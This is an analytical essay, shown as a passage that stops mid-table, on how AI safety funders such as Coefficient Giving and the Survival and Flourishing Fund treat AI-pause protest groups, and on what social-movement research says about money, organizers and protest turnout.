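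The Next Web pointed out that money from founders, employees and corporate budgets all comes from the same few companies. Giving away Coefficient Giving's own shares doesn't change that. Donors whose wealth is in Anthropic stock would lose money if a pause succeeded, and Coefficient Giving would have less to distribute. To address this problem, Humans in Control accepts donations from employees of leading AI companies but not from their founders or top executives.

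### Coefficient Giving's priorities in 2026

Coefficient Giving expanded greatly in 2026, mostly in areas it already favored. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says Coefficient Giving is on track to commit more than $1 billion that year to technical AI safety, security and field-building. That figure covers only AI, so other causes inflate the field's expected 2026 total less than Manifund's description of the money suggested.

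The AI grants it highlighted in September were for research and information. Besides the large grants to Resolution, Redwood Research and Jacob Tsimerman's institute, it was giving $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. It didn't mention protests, local groups or any other public organizing.

Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main thing that limits its impact. This could count against protest groups even if the staff liked them, since a small grant can take nearly as much work as a large one. PauseAI US projected a budget of $440,000 for 2026, and the Redwood grant is more than 150 times that. (Elmore said the $440,000 was in line with the year before. If so, PauseAI US cost more in 2025 than its late-2024 budget implied, and the middle estimate of the grassroots share that year rises from 0.16% to about 0.18%.)

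The funder has made very successful small grants before. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student-run side project that became MATS, which now trains around 100 AI safety researchers at a time. MATS started with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. By that standard, PauseAI US isn't too small or too informal to consider.

Decisions have also become quicker. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving approved the grant for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. A grantmaker who wanted to fund an organizing group might find it easier than in 2023 because fewer people have to be convinced, as long as Good Ventures or another donor was willing to pay.

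Coefficient Giving's most visible policy change was in Washington, where it hired Caleb Watney, co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress, as its first managing director of public policy. He oversees its work on US AI policy and its relations with government. This strengthens efforts to influence policy through direct contact with officials, though he could in principle also recommend funding groups that apply pressure from outside.

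Most of the gaps that Coefficient Giving says it wants to fill also call for specialists. In December 2025, Muehlhauser listed several in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*. He wanted policy work and advocacy in neglected countries, better security for AI models, and technology to verify that countries keep to AI treaties. A treaty to pause AI would need that technology, so PauseAI could benefit from it without receiving any of the money. He named no grassroots project, but he said there were many more gaps than he had listed.

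Muehlhauser blamed the gaps mainly on a lack of promising applications. But some groups were trying to organize the public and needed money. PauseAI US had appealed for funding in late 2024, and PauseAI Global and PauseAI UK did so in 2026. His team may have judged these groups unpromising, or never considered them.

Some of Coefficient Giving's calls for applications have been broad enough to include public engagement. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, invited individuals and organizations anywhere in the world to propose ways of reducing catastrophic risks from AI. A separate call for projects that help the field grow covers events, groups and media. A national network of campaign chapters would still be an unusual applicant for either.

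In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* asked founders to build new organizations like the safety institutions other industries have. Its examples are aviation's accident investigators, medicine's trial regulators and finance's independent auditors, all staffed by professionals. Its examples don't include the campaigns that won many of those industries their safety laws.

Grants under the call start at $200,000 and can exceed $200 million. The minimum grant would fund PauseAI US for more than five months. Many of the qualifications in the call are technical, such as experience with machine learning or security-critical systems, but they also include founding nonprofits and communicating well with non-technical audiences. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* invites ideas that aren't on its list of initiatives, including new teams at existing organizations.

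A grassroots group could therefore apply, but Coefficient Giving automatically filters out proposals that don't deal directly with catastrophic risks from AI. A new chapter program at PauseAI should pass that filter, but campaigns about jobs, copyright or data centers, such as those run by Irreplaceable and Pull The Plug, probably wouldn't.

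## How other funders have decided about protest groups

Protest groups have had two large institutional backers, the Future of Life Institute in 2025 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2026. Neither appears to have published a detailed case for funding protest, and the funders that haven't backed protest groups have said even less. The best evidence of funders' reasons is how they choose grants and what they have told other advocacy groups.

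### How SFF divides its money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) works out its grants with an algorithm rather than a vote by its evaluators, whom it calls "recommenders". For each application, an evaluator draws a curve showing how much good they think each extra dollar would do. A typical curve starts high and falls as the money reaches less urgent needs. Jaan Tallinn, the donor, draws a similar curve for each evaluator, showing how much he values letting them direct another dollar. The algorithm then combines the curves. In 2025 Tallinn could also adjust the final amounts, according to SFF.

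This process suits groups that divide opinion. Suppose Tallinn lets six evaluators direct $2 million each. Five see no value in a protest group, but the sixth thinks its first $300,000 would do more good than anything else on the list. The group gets $300,000, even though the other five could have blocked the grant in a vote.

The 2025 results fit this description. The round had six evaluators in its Main Track and three each in two smaller tracks, Fairness and Freedom. About a third of the listed grants came entirely from one track. The three Freedom Track evaluators accounted for $504,000 of Encode's $516,000. SFF also simulated an evaluator with the average of everyone's views. That simulated evaluator gave Encode nothing, possibly because the Freedom Track's money already covered Encode's needs.

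A protest group therefore needs only one or two enthusiasts, but they have to be among the people the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) chose. Under SFF's 2026 rules, applicants are also sure of consideration only if they first win a speculation grant from one of its "speculators", whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser selects. Evaluators can add an application without such a grant, but they rarely do, and more than 95% of the applications they considered in past rounds had one.

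### Why protest groups got so little before 2026

PauseAI US got through the first stage in 2024 but received nothing in the main round. SFF counts speculation grants toward the total its evaluators recommend, so a group that already has one may get nothing more. In 2025, for example, the Center for AI Safety had won $433,911 in speculation grants, and the evaluators then recommended only $289,000. The 2024 evaluators may similarly have thought that PauseAI US already had enough. But the group was close to running out of money, so an evaluator who badly wanted it to survive would presumably have recommended more.

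When a prospective donor asked what feedback SFF had given, PauseAI US said it was due some but hadn't received it, and promised to share what it could. It doesn't appear to have published any since, so we can only guess at the evaluators' reasons.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) listed no grants to protest groups in 2025, and a shortage of money doesn't explain it. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists where an extra $5 million or $15 million would have gone, and no protest group appears in either scenario, even though the larger sum would have increased the round by more than 40%. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund would have received another $840,000, and Encode another $170,000. SFF left out amounts that were both under $100,000 and under a tenth of what a group had requested, so a protest group could still have received a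 small sum.

Some of the 2025 evaluators clearly had no objection to stopping AI. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who sat on the Main Track, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work toward superintelligence. The protest groups may not have applied that year, or may not have received a speculation grant. SFF doesn't publish the names of groups it turns down. Sympathetic evaluators may also have looked at PauseAI and thought other groups would use the money better.

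SFF changes its evaluators every round, so a group's chances depend a good deal on who is evaluating. PauseAI Global received nearly $1.5 million in 2026, when it also had new leaders and a paid executive team. That grant makes it unlikely that SFF has a fixed objection to protest. The earlier zeros more likely came from who was evaluating, which groups applied and how ready they looked.

### The 2026 panel

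Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs SFF, can decline to handle a grant even when an evaluator strongly supports it, and is most likely to do so when it thinks the risk of harm outweighs the benefit. In 2026 it asked a panel of nine outside organizations for help with contested cases, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). Members could give a positive or negative opinion, or abstain, on 30 to 35 of the roughly 200 proposals in the round.

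The panel's opinions don't bind SFC. Early messages to evaluators described the panel as able to approve or veto grants. SFC says this came from confusion among its staff, and its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility.

SFC's account, last updated on September 9, doesn't name the proposals or mention protest groups. Three weeks later SFF announced PauseAI Global's grant, so if that was one of the contested proposals, SFC went ahead anyway. PauseAI US and Stop AI weren't on the list of grants. SFC may have objected to them, but it's equally possible that they didn't interest an evaluator or never applied.

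The panel could still make things harder for protest groups. Four members agreed to let SFC name them: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. None of them mainly organizes the public. Three received SFF grants in 2025, so they may have been judging competitors for the same money. SFC tells evaluators how many opinions were positive and negative, but only its staff and funders see who said what. This lets members speak freely, but a rejected group can't find out who objected or answer them.

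SFC expects to consult the panel more often and refuse more AI-related grants if AI makes events more chaotic. Protest groups attract the most recruits during alarming events, as PauseAI did in September 2026, so SFC could become most cautious when these groups have the most use for money.

### What evaluators said about the 2026 round

Some of SFF's evaluators were unhappy for other reasons. One of them wrote in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that SFF had asked for 30 hours of work, but the job took far longer. One task gave evaluators an hour to rate 150 to 200 applications, or about 20 seconds each. The writer didn't think they had read any application in full, and said that evaluators often used AI summaries. The writer still considered SFF's grants moderately good, and guessed that they achieved more than half of what a better system could with the same budget.

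Two of the complaints are directly relevant to protest groups. The evaluator said SFF's recommendations gave too little weight to how soon a group would run out of money and to whether Good Ventures would fund it anyway. PauseAI has had short runways and no known funding of its own from Good Ventures, so evaluators who weighed these factors properly would probably have viewed it more favorably. The process also takes five months from application deadline to decisions, longer than PauseAI US could have lasted in late 2024.

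Ashkie replied that evaluators had to form an opinion on only 50 proposals and could skim the rest. On speed, he pointed out that speculators had approved more than $8 million in grants in April and May 2026. SFC also planned to interview evaluators and improve its software.

His reply didn't address the evaluator's most relevant complaint here, that SFF had tried out confusing eligibility policies, some of them "aimed at avoiding funding a large fraction of 'advocacy' projects". This could mean that SFF wanted to turn down most advocacy projects or to stop advocacy from taking up too much of the round. A second evaluator endorsed the criticisms and said SFF had asked them not to write about their biggest concern until it settled a policy in September. They didn't say what the concern was.

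If SFF did limit advocacy funding in 2026, this seems to have affected professional advocates more than protesters. Encode and three other advocacy groups that SFF had funded in 2025 weren't on the 2026 list, while PauseAI Global was. This is only weak evidence, because the four groups may have found money elsewhere and not applied.

### The Future of Life Institute, Longview and smaller donors

The Future of Life Institute says its grant to PauseAI US was for public awareness and community engagement, but that doesn't explain why it chose a protest group over, say, a video maker. Its own campaigning may help explain the choice. It runs public campaigns such as Protect What's Human, and in 2023 it called for a pause in AI training. A funder that already campaigns publicly for slower AI development has less reason to worry about being associated with others who do.

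Longview Philanthropy funds advocacy but discloses very little about it. Longview says it directed more than $50 million in 2025, and that its AI team supported "underfunded priority areas such as U.S. policy advocacy". It doesn't say who received that money. It sends reports on its private funds only to their donors, which leaves it free to back confidential or riskier projects. Its public Emerging Challenges Fund raised $1.5 million in 2025 and made six grants for policy and research. Longview is now closing that fund, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

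Longview could therefore have made a confidential grant to a protest group. But if the unconfirmed tally of PauseAI Global's income is right, it can't have received more than about €188,000 from Longview by the end of 2025.

The Long-Term Future Fund seemed a better fit for protest groups. It made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, averaging about $43,000. Caleb Parikh, who led it, wrote in *Closing the LTFF* (2026) that it closed partly because other funders had started funding the same kinds of work and its part-time managers had other work they thought more valuable. He also wrote that many of the grants he was most excited about, including some for work close to policy and nonpartisan advocacy, created legal or reputational risks for the fund's parent, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Over time he came to consider only what the parent could easily handle.

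Parikh thought this was a reasonable choice for the parent. But it means some proposals lost out for reasons unrelated to how much good they might do. He didn't say whether any of them came from protest groups.

Two successors may be easier to approach. Lightcone Commons, which will distribute most of the fund's remaining money, uses a version of SFF's process and plans a round about every three months. It accepts lobbying groups and organizations outside the United States. EA Funds, which ran the old fund, has started the Transformative AI Fund for early-stage projects. Most of its grants will be under $150,000, which would be about the right size for a new PauseAI chapter. The new fund's stated focus is technical safety and governance, but it takes applications from anyone and hopes to find projects it wouldn't have thought to ask for.

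Individual donors on Manifund, such as Greg Colbourn, don't need to persuade a committee, but they often check what professional grantmakers did. The prospective donor who asked PauseAI US about SFF's feedback was wondering how much to read into other funders' refusals. A refusal might reveal a real problem, but if everyone follows a few grantmakers, their mistakes can leave good groups without money.

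Refusals from several funders are stronger evidence against a group if the funders decided independently. Suppose each funder turns down 60% of good groups and 90% of bad ones. One refusal then multiplies the odds that a group is bad by 1.5, and five independent refusals multiply them by about 7.6. If four of the funders copied the first, all five refusals together multiply the odds by only 1.5. AI safety grantmakers know one another and share advisers, so their refusals are weaker evidence than the same number of independent refusals would be.

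### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

Most funders turned down the Center for AI Policy, Jason Green-Lowe's lobbying group, even though it didn't organize protests. Its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional offices in two years and ran eight briefings. Three offices accepted its changes to draft bills. SFF had supported it more than once, but Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic and the Long-Term Future Fund refused, and the group ran out of money in 2025.

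Open Philanthropy's refusal was the most informative. The funder told Green-Lowe that it set an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4)s because they are politically sensitive and get less favorable tax treatment. It praised his group's policy ideas but doubted its political skill and found its lobbying record too weak. It also wrote that an ordinary charity could build grassroots support, among other things. PauseAI US is an ordinary charity, so the objection about tax treatment wouldn't apply to it.

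Longview said the group was doing good work but that its donors had more promising options. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection. One of its managers separately told Green-Lowe that he found political advocacy unpromising in general. Another manager worried that the group was blurring the difference between unreliable AI and AI that might kill everyone. Green-Lowe denied doing this.

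A former employee of the center believed that funders opposed advocacy until he talked to people who knew them. Several of them blamed the center's own mistakes. It had hired too fast and put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and two founding staff members left early. He concluded that most funders would consider funding advocacy but set a standard that few groups could meet.

The center also wanted much stricter laws than most lobbyists in the field, mainly a licensing system for advanced AI with emergency powers for the government. Good Ventures did give a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a lobbying group with a broader and more moderate program. Perhaps ambitious demands worried funders more than a group's methods did. That would count against PauseAI too, since it wants a treaty to stop AI development, which is more ambitious than licensing. But wariness of ambitious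 demands can't explain every refusal, because the manager who worried about blurred messages wanted the center to be blunter about extinction.

Protest seems to face an extra obstacle. Someone familiar with the field's funding guessed that about 2.5% of it went to lobbying and similar advocacy in 2025, a small share but roughly 16 times what the protest groups received.

By 2026, donors in general did not seem to be avoiding politics. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that political groups supporting AI safety or populist opposition to AI companies had spent $44.4 million on the midterms by November 6. The protest groups' known funding for the whole year was about $1.8 million. The election money came partly from donors outside the usual foundations, so it is weaker evidence of what Longview or Coefficient Giving would fund.

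### Who works for the funders

Green-Lowe thinks funders favor research because they employ researchers. In mid-2025 he went through the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of grantmaking staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF. He found one person with clear expertise in political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with a little experience, such as an internship. Fifteen had mainly done research.

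He counted each borderline case as half an advocate and half a researcher, and each of the ten people with a little experience as 15% of an advocate. He also counted three of those ten as half a researcher each. This gave him 19 researchers and 5 advocates, or 3.8 researchers per advocate.

The ratio depends heavily on these weights. Counting all five borderline cases as full advocates, and leaving out the people with a little experience, gives 15 researchers to 6 advocates, or 2.5 to one. Counting only the clear cases gives 15 to one. His borderline cases included jobs that Longview hadn't yet filled, and he left out SFF's anonymous evaluators.

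Green-Lowe sent drafts to all five funders before publishing. Some corrected factual errors, but he says none answered his main point. One grantmaker warned that complaining in public would make it harder to recruit people with political experience. Funders ask outside experts for advice, and one SFF evaluator told him they had mostly relied on people in Washington. Green-Lowe replies that many of these advisers are quite junior and grantmakers can ignore them without having to explain why.

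Green-Lowe also wanted funders to score applications against published criteria, as many ordinary foundations do. One grantmaker feared that groups would do things only to raise their scores, such as holding lots of pointless meetings with congressional staff. Green-Lowe proposed scoring the quality of meetings as well, and letting funders overrule the result if they explained why.

The census shows that funders lack political experience, but it is weaker evidence that this inexperience causes their choices. A funder that believes in research will naturally hire researchers, so that belief could explain both its staff and its grants. Green-Lowe was also writing after these funders had refused to save his organization.

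Green-Lowe's own data suggest that hiring more political experts might do little for protest groups. He rated SFF above average for political expertise, and it funded more advocacy than most, but its 2025 list included no protest groups. Many political experts have spent their careers in offices and committee rooms, and may think a march is a waste of time. A former union or climate organizer would be better placed to judge PauseAI, but Green-Lowe didn't count organizers separately.

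### Which objections a well-run group could answer

Most of the doubts funders have stated are about advocacy in general or about one group. Some of the objections below come from people who argue about PauseAI online but don't make grants.

| Objection | Would it apply to a well-run protest group? |
|---|---|
| Protests could cause a backlash | Partly |
| Campaigning could make AI a partisan issue | Partly |
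| A pause might not work or might do harm | Yes, if the group demands a pause |
| Little evidence shows that protest works | Yes |
| Advocacy causes legal and tax trouble | Mostly not |
| This particular group is weak | No |

A badly run protest can hurt people who weren't involved, for example if officials stop meeting anyone who worries about AI. Good organizers can reduce that risk by taking steps such as banning lawbreaking, as PauseAI does. But they can't control everyone who turns up to a march or claims to share their cause, so a very cautious donor would still have reason to worry.

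Partisanship is a more serious worry in the United States, where a bill backed by only one party can stall for years. The Center for AI Policy's former employee argued that AI would enter politics whatever safety groups did, and he has been proved right. Gage cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their midterm vote. But an issue can matter to voters without dividing them by party, so a protest group could still do damage by making AI partisan. PauseAI US would find it easier to recruit from both parties than Irreplaceable would, because Irreplaceable's founders include climate activists and union leaders.

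A group's good management doesn't matter to a donor who thinks a pause is a bad idea. Some critics also argue that pausing AI is popular as a general idea, but that any actual organization has to choose demands and tactics that drive away many supporters. Others reply that this is a reason to fund ten groups with different demands.

Critics most often cite the movement against nuclear weapons and nuclear power. One said it failed to get rid of the weapons but stopped power plants that would have reduced global warming. Someone replied that the world has about a sixth as many warheads as in 1986, but credited the collapse of the Soviet Union more than the movement. A campaign to pause AI could similarly stop useful products and leave the most dangerous research alone. PauseAI partly addresses this risk by focusing on the most advanced systems, but it wouldn't control the final text of a law.

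Weak evidence is a fair objection to funding protest, but it applies equally to much of the work these funders already support. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told Green-Lowe that cost-effectiveness was so hard to estimate reliably that grantmakers mostly had to make their best guess. It is as hard to tell whether a paper on AI policy has made a catastrophe less likely as whether a protest has, so a funder that accepts this uncertainty for research needs some other reason to reject protest.

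Doubts about a group's staff or record are the easiest for it to address, if it knows about them. Open Philanthropy told Green-Lowe that it doubted his team's political skill, but Longview didn't name any weakness in its letter. A protest group that gets a letter like Longview's can't tell whether to replace its director, change its demands or look for a different donor.

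## What research on social movements says about money and turnout

The supply-side explanation for small AI protests is a version of an old argument in sociology about why some movements grow and others don't. In the 1970s several American sociologists began to argue that money, staff and organization matter more than how aggrieved people are. *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (McCarthy and Zald, 1977) is the best-known statement of this view.

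### Resource mobilization theory

Earlier theorists thought a movement could start only once people shared a grievance and a belief about its cause. McCarthy and Zald doubted this, because several studies had found little or no link between how deprived people were and whether they took part in protests or riots. They were willing to assume that every society always has enough discontent to support a movement, if someone organizes it well and an established group lends it power and resources. They added that organizers can sometimes create the grievance.

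One of their examples is the campaign for Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people. They no doubt needed help with medical bills, but nobody organized them into groups to lobby for it until a bill was already before Congress. Then a lobbying group set up by the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, organized them.

The theory starts from a problem that the economist Mancur Olson described in 1965. If a campaign wins cleaner air, everyone breathes it, including people who stayed home, so each person has a reason to let others do the work. Someone has to make taking part easier or more rewarding, and that takes money and labor.

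McCarthy and Zald distinguish a movement's "adherents", who believe in its goals, from its "constituents", who give it time or money. A cause can have millions of adherents but hardly any constituents. McCarthy and Zald expected more organizations to form as people had more spare money and time. They also thought wealthy sympathizers were especially important, because the people who would gain most from a movement often have little to give.

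But the theory doesn't clearly predict that more money will bring bigger marches. McCarthy and Zald observed that organizations that raise money mainly from outside sympathizers tend to use few of their supporters as labor. Such a group could grow for years by adding staff and mailing lists without ever holding a large march. They also noted that similar organizations differ enormously in how much they get done with the same resources, and that their own evidence came mainly from left-wing groups in the United States.

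### Grievances, sudden events and political openings

In *Patterns of Mobilisation*, Walgrave and Klandermans (2010) complain that treating discontent as a constant led researchers to neglect how grievances develop. In their account, a protest needs demand (people who are prepared to protest about an issue), supply (organizations that offer them something to join) and mobilization, which brings the two together and would be pointless without any demand.

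Walgrave and Klandermans surveyed people at the marches against the Iraq war on February 15, 2003, in eight countries. About half had no ties to any of the organizations staging the march, and in the United States and Britain the figure was 62%. Italy had the lowest figure, 27%, but the researchers there interviewed people on trains to Rome, who had probably planned their trip through an organization. Walgrave and Klandermans also cite Belgium's White March, the largest demonstration the country had seen, where newspapers and broadcasters did more to spread the word than organizations or friends.

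So when an issue dominates the news, a march can fill up with people no organizer has met. Organizations still had to pick a date and a route. The 2003 survey covered only people who came, so we can't use it to estimate how many others heard about the marches and stayed home.

A sudden event can also create a movement. After the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, more than 150,000 people temporarily left their homes. Residents then formed an organization to keep the plant shut and monitor the cleanup.

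Other scholars stress political openings. In *Poor People's Movements* (1977), Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued that poor people win concessions through disruption when a crisis or an electoral shift divides the people in power. They thought formal organizations tame movements, so paying for more staff could weaken a movement. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university lecture slides, says the two sides of the debate that followed roughly agreed that organizations do have this taming effect but sometimes help groups win.

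The sociologist Doug McAdam used the US civil rights movement to build a rival general theory of social movements in *Political Process and the Development of Black Insurgency* (2000), first published in 1982. He gave weight to political openings, the churches and other institutions Black communities already had, and a growing belief that protest could work.

These theories conflict less than they seem to. Even if people march in response to events, money may determine which groups still exist to take them in. Suzanne Staggenborg's research on the American abortion rights movement supports this. She found that professional staff helped organizations survive unfavorable periods but also moved them toward more conventional tactics, so a donor who pays for a group's survival may make it less disruptive.

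### From sympathy to attendance in The Hague

On October 29, 1983, about 550,000 people marched in The Hague against a plan to station American cruise missiles in the Netherlands. Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema interviewed a sample of residents of one Dutch community before and after the march, and published the results in 1987. Their study is unusually useful because it includes people who stayed at home.

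According to *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter, 74% of the sample opposed the missiles and 4% attended the Dutch march against them. The attendance figure is plausible, since the 550,000 people who marched were nearly 4% of the Dutch population. Most of the opponents who stayed away had heard about the march but didn't want to go.

| Stage | Share of everyone | Loss at this stage | What paid organizers could change |
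|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed the missiles | 74% | 26 points | Little in the weeks before a march |
| Reached by the campaign | About 60% | 14 points | Most of it, with more leaflets, calls and local groups |
| Wanted to go | About 10% | 50 points | Some of it, mainly through people's friends |
| Attended | 4% | 6 points | Travel and cost, but not illness |

Reaching people is the most obvious job for paid staff, and it is essential. Walgrave and Klandermans point out that nobody the organizers failed to reach attended. But the organizers missed few people, so if they had reached every sympathizer, and the extra people had responded like the rest, turnout would have risen only from 4% to about 5%.

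Five out of six sympathizers who had heard about the march didn't want to go. If twice as many had wanted to go, turnout would have been 8%. People were more likely to go if they thought the march might push the Dutch government to do more against the arms race, even if they didn't believe it would stop the missiles. They also needed to know other people who were going, and friends, relatives and neighbors mattered more than contact from a peace organization.

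An organizer can ask each supporter to bring someone, since she can't befriend thousands of people herself. It's hard to tell from a survey how much that would help, because people with friends in the peace movement may already have been more eager to take part.

Six in ten of those who wanted to go didn't, some because they were ill and others because they had to work. Organizers can hire coaches and sell cheap train tickets. If half of the people who dropped out at this stage had gone, turnout would have been 7%.

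Because gains at each stage multiply, a campaign that reached everyone, doubled the share who wanted to go and halved the share of those people who then stayed home would have brought out about 17% of the population. No organizer could expect turnout anywhere near that high. Klandermans (2015), in *Collective Action*, reports that only 6% to 7% of people in 16 European countries had joined a lawful demonstration of any kind in the previous year.

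People who plan to take part are more likely to follow through when the action takes less effort. In a later study of a petition against the same missiles, 18.2% of those who intended to sign changed their minds, and 14.8% of the rest still didn't sign. About 70% of those who meant to sign did, compared with 40% of those who meant to march. Here too, those who dropped out tended to have less support from people around them or less contact with others who signed.

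Evidence from Three Mile Island gives more support to the supply-side explanation. Only 13% of the residents who shared the new organization's goals took part in its activities. Of those who didn't, 26% said they hadn't known it existed and 8% said nobody had invited them. If the organization had reached those people and they had joined at the same rate as everyone else, participation would have risen from 13% to about 18%.

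That is a sizable gain, though people may find it easier to say they hadn't heard of a group than to admit they didn't care. Staff would have trouble addressing many of the other reasons. The second most common was family and personal preoccupations, at 18%, and another 9% were against joining any group.

### Foundation grants to the civil rights movement

In a 1986 study, J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert compared newspaper records of Black protest with grants to civil rights organizations to examine whether outside money had started the movement or changed its direction.

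As *Organizational Issues* summarizes the results, protest came before outside funding, and grants fell after 1973, once disruption had declined. Funders also favored moderate organizations, especially after the mid-1960s, and their grants moved activity toward professional groups, an effect Jenkins and Eckert called "channeling". But some foundations knowingly supported militant groups, apparently to help them and not simply to buy them off, and the grants didn't seem to distract the movement from its demands for Black power.

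In 1984 Herbert Haines found a related pattern, in which moderate organizations received more outside money as other groups became more militant. This suggests that radicals frightened donors into supporting the moderates. A protest group can therefore raise a good deal of money for its cause while receiving very little of it.

The timing of particular grants mostly fits this pattern. The Rockefeller Archive Center describes a cluster of Ford Foundation grants from 1965 to 1970, after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964. But a few foundations moved early. *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement* notes that the Field Foundation began to support the NAACP, the largest civil rights organization, in 1953. That year two other foundations began to fund voter education projects at the Highlander Center, which later gave movement leaders training and tactical advice. *Freedom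 Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (Dobson, 2014) says that a handful of foundations gave the movement's leading organizations modest but useful support.

Early money could also influence a movement's priorities. *The Price of Civil Rights* argues that the NAACP's biggest funder, the Garland Fund, helps explain why the organization gave up its campaign against racial violence and concentrated on education.

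The civil rights movement still had resources when it began. During the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955, church finance committees collected money, ministers recruited from the pulpit, and people used church meetings to plan. Local people supplied most of what a foundation might have paid for. The movement is therefore evidence against the idea that outside donors start movements, but it is consistent with the idea that movements need money and organization.

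The order of events matters when comparing funding with turnout. If donors gave every movement $10 for each person who had marched the year before, movements with big marches would have big budgets even if the money achieved nothing. A dramatic event can also bring in recruits and donations in the same month. PauseAI's surge in sign-ups and its largest known grant both came in September 2026, but neither necessarily caused the other.

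Even when funding comes before a large turnout, the funding may not have caused the turnout. Groups raise money for marches they already expect to be large, and funders look for groups that are about to grow. Separating cause from effect takes something close to an experiment.

### Paying students to attend a march in Hong Kong

Bursztyn, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Political Engagement*, ran an experiment with university students in Hong Kong, where democracy supporters marched every July 1 until a few years ago. Before the 2017 march, the researchers offered randomly selected students money to collect information that would help estimate the size of the crowd. The students had to be at the march to do the job, but they weren't paid to support the cause.

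The researchers also varied how many students in the same subject and year were offered the job, so they could compare students who got the offer when many of their classmates did with students who got it when almost none did.

The offer raised attendance at the 2017 march and at the next year's march, when no payment was offered. The later effect appeared only among students with enough classmates who had received the same offer.

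Because the offers were made at random, this is much stronger evidence than a survey would be that going with people you know matters. It suggests that an organizer with money for 100 train tickets should offer them to ten existing groups of friends, or to a few whole student societies, before offering them to 100 strangers. It doesn't show how many people a paid organizer could recruit, because the march was already an annual tradition and the researchers paid those who marched, which a protest group could hardly do without losing its credibility.

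In another Hong Kong experiment, Cantoni, Yang, Yuchtman and colleagues (2019) told some students before the 2016 march how many of their fellow students planned to go. Students who learned that more were going than they had thought became less likely to attend, perhaps because they felt less needed. The experiment, reported in *Protests as Strategic Games*, tested Klandermans's argument that people who expect a small turnout will stay at home and so make their prediction come true. The result complicates the usual advice to organizers about crowds, because a group that advertises a huge expected turnout may lose some of the people it already had.

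### Paid organizers and trained volunteers

Research on paid staff is mixed. *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization*, an annotated reading list for a sociology course, summarizes a 1994 article by Robert Kleidman, who found that professionals sometimes help a group mobilize volunteers and sometimes hinder it. The list also covers Dana Fisher's criticism of groups that outsource door-knocking to canvassing firms. She argues that these firms wear out idealistic young people and hurt the movements they work for. One canvassing organization has published a defense.

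Kenneth Andrews and colleagues (2010) measured participation more directly. They surveyed local groups of the Sierra Club, a large American environmental organization, and their leaders, and judged each group partly by how involved its members were and how well it developed new leaders. Money and favorable local conditions helped, but the study mainly found that groups did better when they had more committed activists, a fuller program of activities and leaders who worked independently.

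This is weak evidence for spending money on training volunteers to run things. Committed activists may make a group effective, or an effective group may attract committed activists, and it's hard to tell which from a survey. The study also didn't compare groups with and without a paid organizer.

Marshall Ganz's study of California farmworkers suggests that counting money alone can mislead. Between 1959 and 1966, the Agricultural Workers Organizing Committee and the United Farm Workers both tried to unionize the workers. The Committee had more resources, but the United Farm Workers succeeded. Ganz, a former United Farm Workers organizer, says it succeeded because its leaders were more motivated, knew more about the workers and came up with better strategy.

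Raising money can conflict with organizing people. Pamela Oliver and Mark Furman studied the John Birch Society, a right-wing American group, and concluded that organizations raise money mostly at the national level and get people to act mostly at the local level. National offices need professional staff and donations to pay them, while local activists want their own projects and may resent sending money to headquarters. It is hard for one organization to do both well, and a donor may overlook this if the national office writes all the grant applications.

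### Harms that haven't happened yet

Most of these movements were about problems people were already living with, such as segregation, low farm wages or a damaged reactor a few miles away. The Dutch peace movement is the closest precedent for a cause whose worst harms lie in the future. No nuclear war had happened in Europe, yet three-quarters of the people surveyed opposed the missiles and hundreds of thousands marched.

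Even so, the Dutch organizers had advantages that a campaign about a distant danger may lack. The government faced a specific decision about missiles on Dutch soil, so people could see what a march might influence. Klandermans gives a smaller example, a plan to build a waste incinerator next to a neighborhood. The harm is in the future, but the residents immediately recognize themselves as a group and know whom to blame. When a risk falls on everyone, people have no obvious group to act for.

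The emotions may also differ. Klandermans reports that anger makes people more likely to protest, fear makes them less likely to, and people who feel powerless are more prone to fear. A warning that AI could kill everyone might well frighten people more than it angers them. None of these studies tested whether good organizers can turn that fear into anger, or at least into a sense that marching would help.

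Researchers also tend to study movements that became large enough to notice. If campaigns about future dangers usually fail to attract anyone, they leave few marches to survey and few grants to analyze. None of the studies randomly assigned funding to some protest organizations and not others, which would be the most direct test of whether funding raises turnout.

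## Whether low funding explains small AI protests

Low funding is probably one reason AI protests are small. Far more people worry about AI than the protest groups have had the staff to contact, and turnout in London has grown since PauseAI began paying organizers. But the biggest jump in support followed a news event rather than a grant, and most voters still care more about the cost of living than about AI. Nobody appears to have tested how much each factor matters.

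### What each explanation predicts

The supply-side and demand-side explanations predict different things in four situations.

| Situation | If supply is the limit | If demand is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A group gets money and hires staff | Turnout rises over the following months | Turnout barely changes |
| Two cities are equally worried, but only one has an organizer | The city with the organizer has much bigger protests | Both have small protests |
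| Alarming news breaks and no grants follow | Many people sign up, but few march because nobody organizes them | Sign-ups and turnout both rise |
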